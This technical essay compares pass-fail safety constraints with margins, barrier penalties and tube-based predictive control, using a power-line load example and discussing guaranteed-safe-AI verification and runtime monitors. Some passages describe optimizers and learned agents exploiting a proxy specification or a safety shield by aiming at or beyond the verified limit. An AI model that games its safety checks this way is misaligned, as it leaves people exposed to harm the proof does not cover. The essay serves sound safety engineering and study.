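# Barrier penalties and safety margins compared with pass-fail safety constraints

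## Safe sets, verified limits and the optimizer

Constrained optimization is the search for the best decision among those that meet some requirement. Grid operators do this when they send as much power down a line as they can without overheating it, and so does software that plans a robot's path around people. Safety requirements are often pass-fail, meaning that a decision is either inside the permitted region or outside it, and all decisions inside count as equally acceptable. An optimizer often chooses a decision exactly on the edge of that region, so a small error in where the edge was drawn can make the decision unsafe.

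Engineers can also write the requirement as a tightened constraint, which moves the limit inward by a fixed amount, or as a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the system nears the limit. For a system that moves over time, they can use a control barrier function, which caps how fast the system approaches the limit. Notation makes it easier to see how far from the limit each method keeps the system, and with what drawbacks.

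### Objective, constraint function and margin

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the decision with the best score. It may be a numerical solver, a trained neural network or a person with a spreadsheet. The score comes from the objective, a function f(x) that assigns a number to each decision x. The constraint function h also assigns a number to each decision, but this number concerns safety only: h(x) is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The safe set consists of all decisions with h(x) at least zero. The pass-fail problem is then:

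maximize f(x) subject to h(x) ≥ 0

Where the objective is a cost, the optimizer minimizes it instead, and the rest stays the same.

We write x* for the optimizer's final decision. The margin is h(x*), the distance between that decision and the limit in the units of h. A margin of zero means that the system is at the limit. The units matter because 1 − x and 100(1 − x) describe the same safe set, but a point with a margin of 0.05 under the first has a margin of 5 under the second.

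The multiplier λ measures how much the optimizer could gain from a looser limit. Suppose we relax the limit by a small amount ε, so that the requirement becomes h(x) ≥ −ε, and let V(ε) be the best score the optimizer can then reach. The multiplier is the rate at which that score rises as the limit begins to loosen, λ = V′(0). If λ is 10, relaxing the limit by 0.01 raises the best score by about 0.1, and if λ is zero, relaxing it slightly doesn't raise the score.

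An ordinary optimizer stops at the safety limit, h = 0, when the objective is still improving as a decision moves outward across it. Every point just inside the limit then has a better neighbour slightly further out, so none of those points can be the best, and the search continues until the constraint stops it. If the objective instead peaks inside the safe set, no small move from the peak improves the score, so the optimizer stays there with a positive margin. Removing the constraint would then change nothing, unless a higher peak lies beyond the limit. For reasonably well-behaved problems, both cases satisfy the textbook condition λ · h(x*) = 0, which means the multiplier λ can be positive only if the margin h(x*) is zero.

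### What a proof covers

Someone has to supply h and show that the system keeps it from going negative. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides this work among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect the world. Formally, it takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. It returns a set because designers cannot always assign a single probability to what they do not know. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy (the rule the system uses to pick its actions). The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number, and a system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" if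 the result falls in a permissible range. The strongest result is a proof that the probability of failure is zero, but weaker results, such as a sound upper bound on that probability, also count.

In these terms, "h never goes negative" is one of the simplest possible specifications. It assigns a value of 1 to a policy that stays in the safe set and 0 to one that leaves it. A system can satisfy it completely, and Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications in general to have this property because it relieves optimization pressure.

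All of this holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and quantify the risk in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, this bound falls to about 42% after a year of operation. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation, and many errors do no harm. Whether an error does harm depends a good deal on how close to the limit the system was running.

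Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that builds tools for such proofs. Its possible uses include energy grid balancing. The programme aims to have AI systems do the laborious search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that a small trusted program can check and whose validity implies the safety claim. As that search scales up, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

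*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, is more skeptical of such proofs, arguing that they concern systems of symbols and never the physical world. Its example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. The essay cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so a perfect software proof would have left the other four fifths unchanged.

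One commenter objected that the essay conflates distinct proposals. The essay argues against simulating whole human bodies to find out whether a DNA sequence is harmful, while Dalrymple and colleagues had listed much narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. On the general worry, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to the charge that model-based proofs are unusually fragile, but it does not close the gap between model and world, which is what matters when an optimizer operates at the edge of the safe set.

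### The verified limit and the true limit

The verified limit is the edge of the safe set as the model and the specification describe it. The true limit is where harm begins in the world. A proof that h stays at or above zero concerns only the verified limit.

The two can differ because the model of the world is wrong or because the specification doesn't describe harm correctly. Specification errors are common where the real concern is hard to write down and designers use a measurable stand-in, or proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in ordinary conditions and still fail once a system optimizes against it, so a stronger optimizer needs a more accurate specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, divides the problem further, into property, specification, implementation and reality, and identifies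 a substantial difficulty in each gap between them.

The direction of an error in the verified limit matters as much as its size. If the true limit lies further out than the verified one, the system loses some performance but harms nobody. If the true limit lies further in, decisions between the two limits are harmful even though the proof classes them as safe. An optimizer that settles on the verified limit will make one of these harmful decisions however small the gap is, while a system running well inside the safe set may never come near them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the related point that learned models in general should be judged by whether they stay faithful enough for the decisions based on them, which prediction error alone cannot determine.

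Power lines are a practical example of how the two limits can differ. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, explains that current heats a conductor, making it expand and sag, and that a line that sags too close to a tree may flash over, with a risk of outages and wildfire. Hot air and strong sun lower the current that a line can safely carry, and wind raises it. The line's rating, which is the limit operators work to, therefore depends on assumptions about the weather.

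FERC, the US federal energy regulator, addressed those assumptions in Order No. 881. Many line ratings assume close to worst-case air temperature, such as that of a hot summer day. Actual temperatures are nearly always milder, so for many hours of the year these ratings understate what a line can carry and leave capacity unused. At other times they overstate it, which can cause reliability problems. The order's main remedy is the ambient-adjusted rating, which operators recompute from forecast air temperature and from day or night solar heating. Only a more elaborate kind, the dynamic line rating, also accounts for wind.

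Idaho National Laboratory used local weather and terrain to calculate how often 11 line segments would exceed their thermal limits if the current always equalled 100% of the ambient-adjusted rating. The conductor exceeded its limit between 4.4% and 60.2% of the time, depending on the segment, and the variation correlated with wind speed. These figures describe a line at full rating at every moment, so they don't measure how often working lines overheat. But an optimizer would run a line that way if each extra unit of load were profitable. The result also suggests a drawback to better models. The old worst-case temperature probably provided slack that nobody had designed as a safety margin, and using a more accurate temperature removes that slack while the error about wind remains.

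### The power-line example

A simplified version of this problem is enough to compare the forms of constraint. A controller chooses the load x on a single line, where x = 1 is the full rated load. Each unit of load is worth p, so the controller maximizes px. The verified limit is x ≤ 1. The constraint function h(x) = 1 − x is the fraction of rated capacity left unused, so at a load of 0.8, h is 0.2.

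The price p is either 1 or 10. The safe set is the same at both prices, and only the incentive to approach the limit changes. If a form of constraint lets the margin depend on the load's value, the margin will differ between the two prices.

On a hot day the true limit falls to 0.95. The model does not account for heat, so h is still 1 − x and every proof about h remains valid. But harm now begins once x exceeds 0.95, so only decisions with a margin h of at least 0.05 remain harmless.

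A 5% drop is realistic. Climate Change in Australia, a climate-projection service, reports an analysis of lines run by the network operator TransGrid. The analysis found that warming could cut the lines' theoretical summer-day rating by an average of 2.3% by 2078 in a low-emissions scenario and 5.1% in a high-emissions one, against a 2003 baseline. These are gradual changes in an average, not drops on a single hot afternoon, but they show how sensitive ratings are to heat.

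The example also includes a case where the objective does not push the load toward the limit. Here the controller instead minimizes (x − 0.5)², as it might for equipment that runs best at half load. The minimum is at x = 0.5, well inside both the verified limit and the hot-day limit, so a constraint does not need to change the load. A method that moves the load away from 0.5 anyway worsens performance to provide protection that the system did not need.

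The example is simpler than a real case because it fixes the size of the error in advance, which a real operator would not know. Even so, two questions about any form of constraint have definite answers in the example: where the optimizer settles, and what someone can still prove about the system when it does.

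## Pass-fail constraints and the free region inside them

We can write a pass-fail constraint as a cost that is zero everywhere in the safe set and infinite everywhere outside it:

I(h) = 0 if h ≥ 0

I(h) = ∞ if h < 0

The optimizer then minimizes −f(x) + I(h(x)). It reaches the same decision as before, because no gain in f can offset an infinite penalty. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe call I an indicator function and use this rewriting to introduce algorithms for constrained problems.

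A pass-fail constraint adds zero penalty everywhere inside the safe set. On the power line, a load of 0.999 has an h of 0.001 and a load of 0.5 has an h of 0.5, but neither is penalized, so the optimizer chooses between them using only the objective. We can call the inside of the safe set the free region, since the optimizer can move anywhere in it without penalty. At the edge, the penalty jumps from zero to infinity. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in their chapter *Interior-point methods* that the sum of the objective and this penalty generally isn't differentiable, so a solver can't apply Newton's method to it.

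Only the sign of h matters here, so designers have to agree on where the limit is, and on nothing else about h.

### Where the load settles

With the objective px, each extra unit of load adds p to the score, so the load rises to its limit of 1 at any positive price, even 0.001. If the limit loosens by ε, the best score rises from p to p(1 + ε), so the multiplier equals p. The incentive to cross the limit is therefore ten times as strong at the higher of the two prices, although the load is the same at both.

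On the hot day the load exceeds the true limit by 0.05, even though the proof still holds. If the true limit had fallen only to 0.999, the load would still have exceeded it by 0.001. When an optimizer runs at the verified limit, any error in the harmful direction puts it over the true limit by the same amount.

With the objective (x − 0.5)², the constraint changes nothing and the load stays at 0.5.

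| Objective | Load | Margin | Multiplier | Excess on the hot day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Maximize 10x | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Minimize (x − 0.5)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

When the objective already keeps a system away from the limit, a pass-fail constraint has the advantage of leaving the system's behavior unchanged, with no loss of performance on the objective.

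In practice, solvers accept small violations of even the verified limit because computers round numbers. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, part of the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, says that a constraint counts as met if the violation is within a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default. Slightly infeasible solutions in this "gray zone" can therefore pass, although the solver doesn't deliberately search for them. Other solvers also have tolerances, but their definitions and defaults vary, according to *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for the optimization modelling package JuMP.

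This tolerance could allow a load of 1.000001 on the line. That excess is 50,000 times smaller than the one on the hot day, so it hardly matters here. But Gurobi's tolerance is absolute, so the units of h matter after all. If engineers write the limit as 0.001(1 − x) ≥ 0, perhaps because they measure load as a share of regional capacity, the same tolerance allows a load of 1.001.

Poorly chosen numbers can make the effect much larger. In one of the manual's examples, the constraint is x ≤ 1,000,000y, where y is a switch set to 0 or 1 and x should be zero when y is 0. The solver accepts values of y within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number, so a y of 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but lets x reach 9.999. If x can never exceed 1,000, replacing 1,000,000 with 1,000 reduces the error to about 0.01.

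### Blocking, replacing and projecting actions

Enforcing a pass-fail limit is harder when the optimizer is a learned agent. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it tries many unwanted actions during training. Some methods keep the agent within the limit both during and after training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) searched the literature for such methods and found 47 qualifying papers.

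All of these methods rely on a safety function, which takes a state and an action and returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. The function typically computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to, and possibly some it couldn't. It then checks that all of those states are safe and that the agent can stay safe from each of them until the end of the episode. The second check matters because a car speeding toward a wall may not have hit anything yet but may already be unable to avoid a crash. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

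The guarantee follows by induction. If the agent starts in a state with at least one verified action, and each verified action leads only to states that also have one, then the agent always has a safe action available until the episode ends. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they make the agent take one. Suppose an agent on the power line can propose any load from 0 to 1.25, and it proposes 1.2:

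- Action masking, or blocking, removes unverified actions from the agent's choices. With a short list of actions, this means setting the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescaling the rest. With a continuous range, a simple version squeezes the whole range into the safe part, so that 1.2 becomes 0.96.
- Action replacement discards an unsafe proposal and substitutes a safe action, which may be a random one or the output of a failsafe controller. Here 1.2 might become any load between 0 and 1.
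- Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, so 1.2 becomes exactly 1.

Replacement, masking and projection all guarantee that the agent only carries out verified actions, but they have different requirements. Replacement needs just one safe action in each state. Masking needs a large enough set of verified actions for the agent to learn anything, and the continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues propose works only for box-shaped sets that share a centre. Projection changes the agent's choice as little as possible, but it needs a measure of distance between actions and an optimization problem that the computer can always solve.

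For the guarantee to hold, Krasowski and colleagues also require a "conformant" model, one whose predictions cover everything the real system might do, and observations that are accurate within known bounds. A line model that ignores heat isn't conformant. On the hot day, its safety function would still return 1 for a load of 1, so all three methods would allow that load.

An agent that earns px will learn to get as close to the limit as the method allows, even under replacement and masking, which don't move unsafe proposals onto the limit. Suppose its proposals scatter evenly within 0.02 of the load it aims for. Under projection, every proposal above 1 becomes 1, the best load available, so the agent does best by aiming at 1.02 or higher, where every proposal is projected. Under replacement with a random safe load, a proposal above 1 becomes a load of 0.5 on average, so the agent does best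 by aiming at 0.98, where it never overshoots and its loads fall between 0.96 and 1. Under masking, it proposes the highest load the mask allows.

The price does not affect any of these results. Replacement leaves a small gap on average, but the gap comes from the agent's own imprecision, not from errors in the model, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more accurate. On the hot day, every one of those loads is still above 0.95.

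Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods in simulation on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone that flies in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The unprotected agents violated the safety limits during training, even after their performance levelled off, while the protected agents never did. On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Adding a penalty whenever the agent proposed an unsafe action improved both replacement and projection.

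This fits the idea that projection gives an agent little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. It is weak evidence about margins, though, because both tasks reward the agent for staying near a point well inside the safe set. The tasks resemble the half-load objective more than the objective px.

Projection had two further problems in these experiments. An action at the edge often left the agent with few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with almost none. Small numerical errors could also make an action at the edge unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that future methods might project to a point some learned distance inside the set, which would be a form of tightening. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that in uncertain real environments it is better to replace an unsafe action with the one that takes the system furthest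 from danger.

### The case for pass-fail

One reason to prefer a limit with no margin, despite these results, is that other people can check it easily. To confirm that a load of 0.97 was allowed, an auditor only has to check that 1 − 0.97 isn't negative. They don't need to know what the operator was trying to achieve or how much the power was worth. Penalties make this harder because they leave the final level to the optimizer.

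The verdict also stays the same when the objective changes. A regulator can approve the limit x ≤ 1 before anyone knows the price of power, and a company can retrain its agent for a new task without renegotiating the limit. This is useful when the people who set the limits don't build the optimizer.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, makes a historical argument for clear limits. The post dates from 2022, and davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, the lead author on guaranteed safe AI. He notes that people's informal judgments about outcomes are inconsistent, and suggests that laws, as increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, have done a lot to reduce bad outcomes. I think this supports having explicit limits more than it supports having no margin. Speed limits are explicit, and nobody concludes from them that driving at exactly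 the limit is as safe as driving well below it.

A pass-fail constraint depends heavily on where its limit is set. Krasowski and colleagues note that a method with hard guarantees always prioritizes safety over performance, so an overly conservative safety function can leave a self-driving car parked at the roadside forever. Designers who want a useful system therefore have a reason to move the verified limit outward, which uses up any margin that might have been needed to cover errors in the model.

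### Specifications that a system can satisfy completely

Another argument for pass-fail constraints is that a system can fully satisfy them. Reducing the load below 0.5 does not satisfy the constraint x ≤ 1 any better, so an optimizer gains nothing under that constraint by, for example, cutting off the city.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to provide this relief from optimization pressure. They explain in a footnote that this is why they don't allow specifications to contain unbounded evaluations of the state of the world. A system can only satisfy a specification completely if the degree of satisfaction has an upper bound. A target such as "make people as safe as possible" might have no such bound, and an optimizer could then always find more to do.

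A specification needs a best score that the system can attain, not just an upper bound. Suppose it scores a system at 1 − 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of safety checks the system has run. The score stays below 1, but each additional check raises it, so the system always has a reason to run another.

davidad's earlier proposal has this property. He hypothesizes that people could find a set of understandable features of the future, each with a value of zero or below, such that humanity is very likely to survive if all of them are near zero. He also assumes that existing science would make it feasible to bring them all to zero, where they saturate, meaning that they can't improve any further. He later described the post as largely outdated by his plans for the Safeguarded AI programme, but the idea is still a clear example of a specification that a system can finish.

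For the power line, such a feature could be the smaller of 1 − x and 0, where x is the load. It equals −0.2 at a load of 1.2, rises to zero at a load of 1, and stays at zero for all lower loads. Unlike the indicator function, it varies with the size of an overload, but it is just as flat inside the safe set.

The proposal requires some slack, since values near zero should also be safe. The true limit would therefore have to lie a little beyond the verified one. On the hot day it falls short of the verified limit, and a load of 1 is harmful even though the feature has reached its best possible value.

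Saturation relieves the pressure if the specification is all that the system pursues. One commenter on the post illustrated this with a task in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate with no other large-scale effect on the world. The specification is a single statement that the policy does this with fairly high probability under every model in a conservative set. Because the task is part of the specification, a policy that meets the statement has nothing left to gain, and adding a third strawberry would violate it. The commenter thought that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the set of models, and expected a working version to involve some new and milder kind of optimization.

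In the power line example, this corresponds to a price of zero. All loads from 0 to 1 then score equally, so nothing pushes the controller toward the limit.

But because the constraint has no effect inside the limit, it doesn't create a safety margin. If the line starts out overloaded at 1.2 and the controller reduces the load until the feature reaches zero, the load stops at exactly 1. Similarly, if a specification allows a 1% chance of failure, a policy with a 0.99% chance passes, and the specification provides no incentive to find a safer one.

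The argument fails when the system maximizes something else subject to the specification. If the controller maximizes px while keeping the feature at zero, the load goes to 1 at any positive price, just as it did under the ordinary pass-fail constraint. Saturation removes only the pressure that comes from the specification, so the pressure from p still pushes the load to the edge of the free region.

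The concrete proposals would also work this way. In davidad's 2022 plan, a learning algorithm searches for policies that do well on stakeholders' preferences, and a bargaining procedure then selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. If one stakeholder wants more power on the line and nobody objects, a load of 0.9 isn't Pareto-optimal, because raising it to 1 helps that stakeholder without hurting the others. Dalrymple's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme likewise calls for policies that combine safety guarantees with high performance in typical situations. A certified controller that outperformed uncertified ones would count as a success for the programme. This goal is reasonable, since nobody will adopt a safe controller that does its job badly, but it means that performance is still something to maximize.

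The thesis does include some protection against a wrong model. When the system can't verify the main policy, a backup policy takes over, giving up some performance for stronger guarantees. This works much like action replacement. It wouldn't help on the hot day, because the main policy would still pass verification. Dalrymple also wants monitors that compare sensor readings with the model's assumptions while the system is running. A thermometer on the power line's conductor could reveal the problem that the proof doesn't cover, but this would help only if operators had time to respond before the heat did damage.

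A defender of the relief argument could reply that the task should have a pass-fail threshold too. The thesis already envisages formal specifications of task success as well as of safety. Suppose the controller only has to deliver a load of at least 0.8, and its objective treats all such loads equally. Then any load between 0.8 and 1 satisfies both specifications, and the pressure is gone. The lost value is at most 0.2p, which is 0.2 at the lower price and 2 at the higher one.

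Even so, the specification doesn't determine where in that range the controller stops. If the controller picks a load at random, it has a 25% chance of exceeding the hot-day limit of 0.95. That is much better than under the objective px, where it is certain to exceed the limit, but the improvement depends on the operator continuing to accept 0.8 as enough. At a price of 10, the operator has a strong incentive to ask for 0.9 next year and 0.99 the year after, and the safety constraint allows both.

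## Tightened constraints

Operators who don't fully trust a limit can stay a fixed distance inside it. A tightened constraint requires h(x) ≥ δ, where δ is a fixed positive number. On the power line, a δ of 0.1 caps the load at 0.9. Designers build similar margins into control barrier functions for moving systems and into high-confidence constraints for language models.

The case for the margin takes two lines of algebra. Let d(x) be the distance from decision x to the true limit, in the same units as h and negative once harm begins. Suppose h overstates this distance by at most δ, and the decision meets the tightened constraint:

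h(x) ≤ d(x) + δ and h(x) ≥ δ

d(x) ≥ h(x) − δ ≥ 0

On the hot day, the true distance d is 0.95 − x and h is 1 − x, so h overstates the distance by 0.05 at every load x. Any margin δ of at least 0.05 therefore keeps the line safe. The operator doesn't need to know that heat causes the error, but does need a correct bound on its size.

A tightened constraint is still a pass-fail constraint. If we define h′ = h − δ, the requirement becomes h′ ≥ 0, which a verifier or auditor can check by the same method as before. An optimizer that stopped at h = 0 now stops at h = δ.

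### The power line with a margin of 0.1

With the objective px, the load rises to 0.9 at any positive price. The score falls from p to 0.9p, so the operator loses pδ, which is 0.1 at the lower price and 1.0 at the higher one.

| Objective | Load | Margin | Loss compared with pass-fail | Distance to the hot-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize x | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Maximize 10x | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
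| Minimize (x − 0.5)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

The line now survives the hot day at both prices. A δ of 0.05 would have been just enough and halved the loss, but to choose it, the operator would have needed to know the exact size of the error. The margin also covers the solver's numerical tolerance, which is 100,000 times smaller.

### What the margin costs

The multiplier gives a general estimate of the loss. Tightening by δ is the same as loosening by −δ, so it lowers the best score from V(0) to V(−δ). For a small δ and a smooth V,

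loss = V(0) − V(−δ) ≈ λδ

On the line, λ equals p and the formula is exact. When λ is zero, the loss is zero to a first approximation, but there may still be a small loss if the original optimum lies between the old and new limits. For example, an operator minimizing (x − 0.95)² would have to move from 0.95 to 0.9, which raises the objective from 0 to 0.0025.

If a network has several limits, each with its own margin, the losses roughly add up. A margin on a limit that the solution was already far from has no effect. The losses come from margins on limits that the solution would otherwise reach, which are also the limits where a small error would do harm.

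Chemical engineers call this margin "back-off". *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an active constraint as one that a plant should hold at its limiting value to run most profitably under current conditions. In practice, plants have to stay short of that value. *Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2011) defines back-off as the difference between the constraint and the chosen setpoint, and gives the same formula for its cost, the multiplier times the back-off.

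His example is a driver in a hurry on a road with a limit of 80 km/h, who sets the cruise control to 75 in case of errors in the speedometer or the controller. At the limit, an 80 km trip takes 60 minutes, and slowing by 1 km/h adds about 0.75 minutes. The formula therefore predicts that slowing by 5 km/h adds 3.75 minutes, while the actual increase is 4 minutes. In convex problems, a broad class that includes this one, each further unit of margin adds at least as much loss as the one before, so the formula never overstates the loss.

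The right amount of back-off depends on whether brief violations matter. Skogestad (2017), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, considers a distillation column whose product must be at least 95% pure. The purity measurement may be off by 1 percentage point, and imperfect control adds a variation of 2 points. If the product goes straight to the customer, the engineer has to allow for both errors and aim for 98%. If it goes into a large mixing tank, the variation averages out and a target of 96% is enough.

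Skogestad recommends reducing back-off wherever possible. His "squeeze and shift" rule is to reduce the variation first and then move the setpoint closer to the limit. If better control cuts the variation in purity from 2 points to 1, the target falls from 98% to 97%. The worst case is still a purity of exactly 95%, so the improvement increases profit but not safety.

Whoever sets δ for the power line has the same incentive. Each 0.01 cut from the margin earns 0.01 at the lower price and 0.1 at the higher one. The optimizer keeps the same margin at both prices, but the people who set it may choose a smaller one when the price is higher.

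Engineers have also used the cost of back-off to decide how to build a control system. *Selection of process control structure based on linear dynamic economics* (Narraway and Perkins, 1993) selects which quantities to measure and which to adjust according to their economic effect, without designing the controller. *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection* (Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti) includes this method among several that assume perfect control. That assumption may be good enough for comparing designs, but it sets the back-off for the controlled quantities to zero, which could cause constraint violations in a real plant. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the back-off by simulating the plant with an actual controller.

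### Margins that grow along a plan

So far the controller has picked one load and held it. But many systems drift, and the controller has to keep correcting them. In model predictive control, the controller measures the current state, uses a model to plan its actions over a horizon of N steps, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* that disturbances and model errors can push the system away from the plan and over a limit.

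They can also leave the controller with no acceptable plan at all. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, start from this problem, and they show that suitably chosen restrictions on the constraints make the controller robust to bounded disturbances. The method has four steps:

1. Treat the actual state as the planned state plus an error.
2. Choose a feedback rule that corrects part of the error at every step.
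3. Calculate the largest error that could have built up by each future step.
4. Tighten the limit on each planned state by that amount.

Suppose changes in demand can move the load on the line by up to 0.02 per step, and the feedback rule halves any existing error. After one step, the error is at most 0.02. After two steps, half of that error remains and another change in demand can add up to 0.02, so the error is at most 0.03.

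| Steps ahead | Largest error | Highest planned load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.035 | 0.965 |
| Many | approaches 0.04 | 0.96 |

In general, if a fraction a of the error remains after each step and the disturbance is at most w, the margin rises toward w/(1 − a). Without feedback to correct the error, the margin would keep growing by 0.02 per step, and a plan could not allow any load 50 steps ahead.

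*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the same kind of recursion to a two-wheeled robot that balances like an upside-down pendulum. For this robot, *a* is 0.815, so the margin can grow to about 5.4 times its initial size.

The possible errors around the plan form a "tube" that contains the system's actual path. The limits on actions also need tightening, because the controller must reserve some of its range for corrections.

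Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) proposed another widely used version in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*. Chisci and colleagues add up the disturbances that could have accumulated by a given step, while Mayne and colleagues use the limit of that sum for the whole plan. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives the formulas for both. On the line, Mayne and colleagues' version would cap every planned load at 0.96. In return, the controller may start its plan from a state slightly different from the measured one, as long as the actual state lies within the tube.

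Designers can work out the margins in advance, so robustness needs little extra computation while the system runs. Rakovic and Mayne (2005) describe a tube controller whose optimization problem is only slightly more complex than it would be without disturbances.

### Why the controller never runs out of plans

The controller has to find a new safe plan at every step. Recursive feasibility means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step, as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. The growing margins make this possible, as the power line example shows.

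Suppose the controller plans loads of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.965, the highest that the margins allow. The worst disturbance then adds 0.02, so the actual load after one step is 1. The controller builds a new plan by taking the rest of the old one and applying the feedback rule. Half of the error remains after the next step, so the planned 0.97 becomes 0.98. A quarter remains after the following step, so 0.965 becomes 0.97. These are the highest loads that the margins allow one and two steps ahead in the new plan.

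The new plan still needs a third load. The designer supplies in advance a simple rule for choosing it, such as moving halfway toward 0.96. This takes the load from 0.97 to 0.965, which again equals the limit. The controller therefore has at least one acceptable plan, though it may find a better one, and the same argument applies at the next step.

*Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a navigation controller in the same way, by shifting the old plan forward and adding one final action that keeps the system in a safe set.

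This argument fails if the margin is a constant 0.02. The old plan could then have had a load of 0.98 at every step, and after the worst disturbance its next load would be 0.99, over the limit of 0.98. The line's controller might well find another plan by cutting the load more sharply, but a heavy vehicle that is already moving too fast may have no other plan that meets its constraints.

These margins cover only the disturbance. On the hot day, a planned load of 0.98 could still become an actual load of 1, which is 0.05 too high. To cover this error as well, the operator has to add it to the disturbance, as Skogestad adds measurement error to control error. The highest planned load is then 0.93 one step ahead and falls toward 0.91 further along the plan.

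### Sizing a margin when the optimizer searches many options

The proof at the start of this section requires h to overstate the true distance by at most δ at the decision the optimizer picks. This is harder to ensure when h is a noisy estimate, because the optimizer is more likely to pick a decision where the overstatement is large.

Suppose a grid planner compares a million ways of dividing output among power stations. A fast simulation estimates each option's distance from the limit, h, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is 0.02. With a margin of 0.04, an option exactly at the limit has only a 2.3% chance of passing, but if all million options were at the limit, about 23,000 would pass. Some options slightly beyond the limit would also pass, and an optimizer set to maximize load would tend to select them.

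We can bound the largest error with a short derivation. Let M be the largest of n normal errors with mean zero. For any t above zero,

exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2)

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all n. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, so

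E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

For σ = 0.02 and a million options, this is about 0.105, more than five times the standard deviation. A margin that covers only the typical error of 0.02 is therefore far too small.

Even a margin equal to the expected largest error isn't a guarantee, since the actual largest error will often exceed its expected value. An operator who wants the chance of any error above δ to be at most α can use

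δ = σ√(2 ln(n/α))

With α = 1%, the margin is about 0.121 for a million options and only about 0.142 for a billion. Neither formula requires the errors to be independent.

These results depend heavily on the errors being normal, because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If the planner knows only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality still gives a valid margin, but a much larger one. For a single option and a 1% risk, the margin is about 0.2. For a million options with a combined risk of 1%, it is 200, while the line's total capacity is 1. A planner who searches that widely has to know something about the tails of the error distribution.

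*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this kind of cautious margin in predictive control. The margin is the estimated spread of the error multiplied by a factor that depends on the chosen level of risk, plus an extra amount in case the estimated distribution is wrong. The extra amount grows as the accepted risk gets smaller.

An error that all options share does not grow as the planner compares more options. On the hot day, every option's h is too high by 0.05, so the planner can add 0.05 to the margin for random errors, for a total of about 0.171.

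It is often more efficient to estimate h again for the chosen option, using a new simulation with independent errors. The new error did not affect the choice, so a margin suited to a single option is enough. This works less well if the planner keeps trying candidates until one passes the second test, because that also selects among options, though usually far fewer.

### When tightening fails

A margin can rule out every decision. If hospitals and other essential customers need a load of 0.92, a δ of 0.1 makes the problem impossible to solve. This isn't safe, because the line will still carry some load and the constraint no longer helps anyone choose how much.

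Designers of predictive controllers can avoid this in several ways. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) minimizes the tightening in advance, so the controller can handle a wider range of starting states. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2026) uses an adaptive component to cancel the part of the uncertainty that acts through the same channel as the control input, so the margins don't have to cover all of it.

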